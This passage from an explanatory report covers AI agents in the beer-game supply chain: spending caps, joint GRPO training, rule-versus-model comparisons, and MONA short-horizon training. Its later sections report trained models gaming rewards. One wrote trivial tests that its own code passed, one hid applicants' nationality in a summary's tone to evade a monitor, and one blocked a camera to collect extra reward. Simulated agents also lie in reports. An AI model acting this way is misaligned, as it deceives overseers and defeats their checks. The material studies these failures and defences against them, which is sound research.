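These charges lead a selfish store to the best target for the chain. With a backlog charge of $10.70 and a holding charge of $0.25, the store should aim for a 97.7% chance of having enough stock (10.70 divided by 10.95). Its orders take four periods to arrive, and in that time customers buy 200 kegs on average, with a standard deviation of 40. The store therefore needs two standard deviations more than the average, which is 280 kegs. *Decentralized Supply Chains Subject to Information Delays* shows more generally that a firm can judge its divisions on separate accounts in this way without harming its overall performance.

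This scheme would suit AI agents because a program can keep the accounts and put the charges in each agent's message without revealing anyone else's data. But it works only if demand is steady enough to calculate the charges and the agents respond to them correctly, and it won't stop agents from neglecting the supply line. Chen and Samroengraja had not yet tried the charges in class when they wrote. The AI beer game experiments charge agents for their actual stock and backlog, so they don't show how a language model would respond to this scheme.

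### Capping what an agent may spend

A limit works even if the agent ignores or misunderstands its instructions. Long and colleagues gave each agent a budget equal to twice the total customer demand over the game, and a program blocked any order the agent couldn't afford. In the 20-week games (see table), this limit cut costs by 25% to 41% for three models and by 3% for Qwen, which could be chance.

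The cap matters most in the worst games. In the 25-week game, it lowered Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its highest cost in 30 games by 45%. The standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 12%. This makes sense, because the cap only restricts an agent that over-orders during a shortage. The cap saved more than in the 20-week game, perhaps because mistakes had more time to grow or because the version of Qwen was different.

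The cap was easy to set in the experiment because the researchers knew in advance how much customers would buy. A real company would have to forecast this, and Long and colleagues warn that too tight a cap can stop an agent from responding to a real change in demand.

For example, suppose a company expects customers to buy 4 cases a week for 25 weeks and caps each stage's orders at twice that total, 200 cases. In week 5, customers start buying 10 a week. The retailer needs to order 34 cases that week, 10 to replace what it sold and 24 to fill its four-week supply line, and 10 a week after that. It reaches the cap in week 20 and can't order more, although customers still want 10 cases a week, so the cap causes the kind of shortage that makes the other stages panic.

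A cap on total spending also doesn't stop an agent from using most of its budget on one order. A weekly limit would, but it could also block a large order that a stage needs when demand rises. A company could instead send unusually large orders to a person for approval, and add up orders over several weeks so that an agent can't avoid the check by splitting them.

### When a rule helps more than a better model

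*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares adding rules with upgrading the model in a series of artificial tasks. In one task, 16 clue cards together identify one of 12 possible answers, but no agent sees enough cards to find it alone. Under the best rule, the cards were split evenly among four agents, a program checked their reports against the cards, and a final agent saw all the valid clues in one table. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 58 percentage points higher under this rule than a 70-billion-parameter model that made the same number of calls without it. When the rule covered too few cards, with three agents seeing two each, the smaller model's accuracy was only 26%.

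Han concludes that a rule is worth more than a better model when three conditions hold:

- The failure comes from what reaches the decision-maker. A stronger model can't use a clue that it never receives.
- The rule relies on something that can be checked.
- The final agent can use the result and couldn't have produced it just as well without the rule.

In a simulation where some agents could gain by lying about what they had seen, inspecting 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. This was 13.5 points better than giving the agents more accurate information without inspections. But when an inspection couldn't reveal a lie, even the largest penalty had no effect. The agents that lied were simple programs. In a pilot with Llama and Mistral models, all 2,400 reports were honest, so the simulation doesn't show that inspections would improve the behaviour of language models.

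Better models can also make a rule unnecessary. In three of Han's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with working rules than with deliberately broken ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gained something from some of the rules, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot.

Unlike an instruction to act in the company's interest, a spending cap meets the condition about checking, because a program can always track what an agent has spent. A strong model may still need a cap even if its average cost looks fine, because its rare bad games can still be expensive. A company should compare the worst games with and without the cap before removing it.

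### Training one model on all four stages

A cap leaves the agent's habits unchanged and only blocks some of their results. Long and colleagues also tried to change the habits themselves by training Qwen-3 4B on the beer game. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Each round of training had five steps:

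1. Copies of one model ran all four stages in a group of simulated games. Customer demand was random, and its average differed from game to game.
2. For each order, a program added up the costs from that week to the end of the game. In the version that worked best, it counted only the costs of the stage that placed the order.
3. The program compared this sum with the sums for the same stage and the same week in the other games.
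4. It adjusted the model so that orders followed by below-average costs became more likely and the others less likely. A penalty kept the model from changing too much at once.
5. The results from all four stages went into the same adjustment, and the next round began with the updated model.

The score for an order in step 3 is

$$A=\frac{\bar C-C}{s}$$

where $C$ is the cost that followed the order, $\bar C$ is the average across the group of games and $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the distributor's costs from week 6 onwards are 90, 100, 110 and 140 in four games. The average is 110 and the standard deviation is about 19. The distributor's order in week 6 scores about +1.1 in the first game and −1.6 in the last, so the model becomes more likely to order as it did in the first. An order may get credit for good luck in one group of games, but over many groups the luck should average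 out.

GRPO needs only the costs that occurred, whereas many similar methods need an extra model to predict future costs from the current situation. Such predictions are difficult in the beer game because each agent sees only its own stage and the costs arrive weeks later.

After training, each copy again saw only its own stage. Long and colleagues tested the model on Sterman's demand pattern, which includes a lasting jump in demand. None of the training games had such a jump, so the model had not simply memorised the test.

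| Qwen-3 4B at all four stages, 30 games of 25 weeks | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Joint training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

(The figures marked "about" come from the percentages in the study.)

Training cut the average cost by 40%. The cap alone achieved a little over half of that saving and made costs about as consistent as training did. Using both gave only a small further improvement, so the cap is a good alternative for a company that can't train its model, for example because it rents one from OpenAI.

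### Whether the shared reward made the difference

Long and colleagues then trained a separate model for each stage, using only that stage's own costs. Chains run by these four models had higher average costs than chains run by the untrained model. The researchers conclude that agents need feedback about the whole chain to coordinate.

Their own results don't support this conclusion very well. The joint version that reached 952 also rewarded each agent on its own stage's costs, and versions that rewarded agents on the total chain cost did worse, so a shared reward can't explain why joint training beat separate training. The clearest remaining difference is that the joint version pooled the experience of all four stages in one model.

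Pooling could help in two ways. A joint model learns from four orders a week instead of one, so the separate models may have had too little practice. A joint model also applies what it learns at one stage to the others. The factory receives the most erratic orders, and if its copy learns not to overreact to a sudden surge, the retailer's copy also reacts less, which makes the surges smaller.

Researchers could find out which matters by training separate models on the total chain cost and giving each as many orders to learn from as the joint model had. If these models still did badly, pooling would be the better explanation. The answer matters in practice because departments that can't agree on a shared bonus may still be willing to pool their records to train one model.

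### The case for short horizons

The successful training method judged each order by all the costs that followed it. However, some AI safety researchers want to train powerful models with a much shorter time horizon, because a model that learns from distant rewards can learn harmful plans as well as useful ones.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some reward hacks take several steps. For example, a delivery agent might persuade customers to accept later delivery dates and then collect a reward for punctuality. Ordinary training can reinforce the first step because of the reward that comes later, even if nobody at the company notices the connection.

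Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes the later rewards. An overseer, who can be a person or another model, instead judges how useful each step is likely to be. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the overseer's approval, the two kinds of training reinforce a step according to

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_t+a_t$$

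The overseer must not base the approval on what happened afterwards. An agent trained this way can still act with the future in mind, but it learns to do so only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. It doesn't necessarily share the short-sightedness of a beer game player who forgets goods on order.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, earning a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

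In another environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, where the monitor didn't detect it. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but was more doubtful about identical finances when the applicant was English. The model trained with MONA made decisions that were about as good as possible without using nationality.

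The last environment was a simple grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in a second box for an extra reward, while agents trained with MONA didn't.

MONA can't prevent a reward hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. Its success also depends heavily on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the loan task, the model went back to passing on applicants' nationality in hidden form when approval was based on letting a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and scoring the result.

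A practical overseer will also make mistakes, and Heath (2026) tested imperfect approval in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the published results for the camera task, agents with ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with perfect approval never did and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of the resulting agents never hacked the reward, but completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so more training might help. But it might also lead to hacking, since an agent that rarely manages the basic task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it.

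### What a company gives up either way

A company that trains its agents on long-term results can lower its costs and handle delays better, but it has to trust its measure of success, because they may find a way to score well that nobody understands. This risk is small in the beer game because the program counts every case and the agents can't change the count. It is larger for an agent that writes its own forecasts, sets its own delivery dates or reports its own results.

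An agent with a short horizon and no approval misses any benefit that comes later. Wang and colleagues prove that this loss can be unlimited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that a naive version of short-horizon training could produce agents that can't plan for the long term.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) points out that a short-sighted agent can also be reckless. Suppose a firm can earn a safe $1,000 each week or take a gamble that has an even chance of earning $3,000 or bankrupting it. An agent that counts only the current week's earnings takes the gamble every week, because it earns $1,500 on average, and the firm has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten weeks. An agent that counted all ten weeks' earnings would take the safe $1,000 until the last week.

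Adding approval fixes this only if the overseer knows what good decisions look like. In the beer game, an order has no effect on this week's costs, so an agent trained with MONA would learn about ordering entirely from the overseer. If the overseer approved of orders that followed the order-up-to policy, the agent would at best learn that policy, which the company could have used directly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method gives up excellent strategies that look wrong to people, and give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake.

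They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to do much harm, and recommended better monitoring instead. That advice becomes less reliable as agents become more capable and companies give them more control.

As a compromise, training can count the rewards for a limited number of further steps and leave the rest to the overseer. In the camera task, longer horizons improved performance at first and then led to hacking. When the overseer's judgement was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but it still did the task without cheating over a range of horizons. For a stage in the beer game, eight weeks might be a reasonable horizon to try. An order takes about four weeks to arrive, so the agent would learn from the delivery and the month after it, but would get no credit for plans that take longer to produce results.
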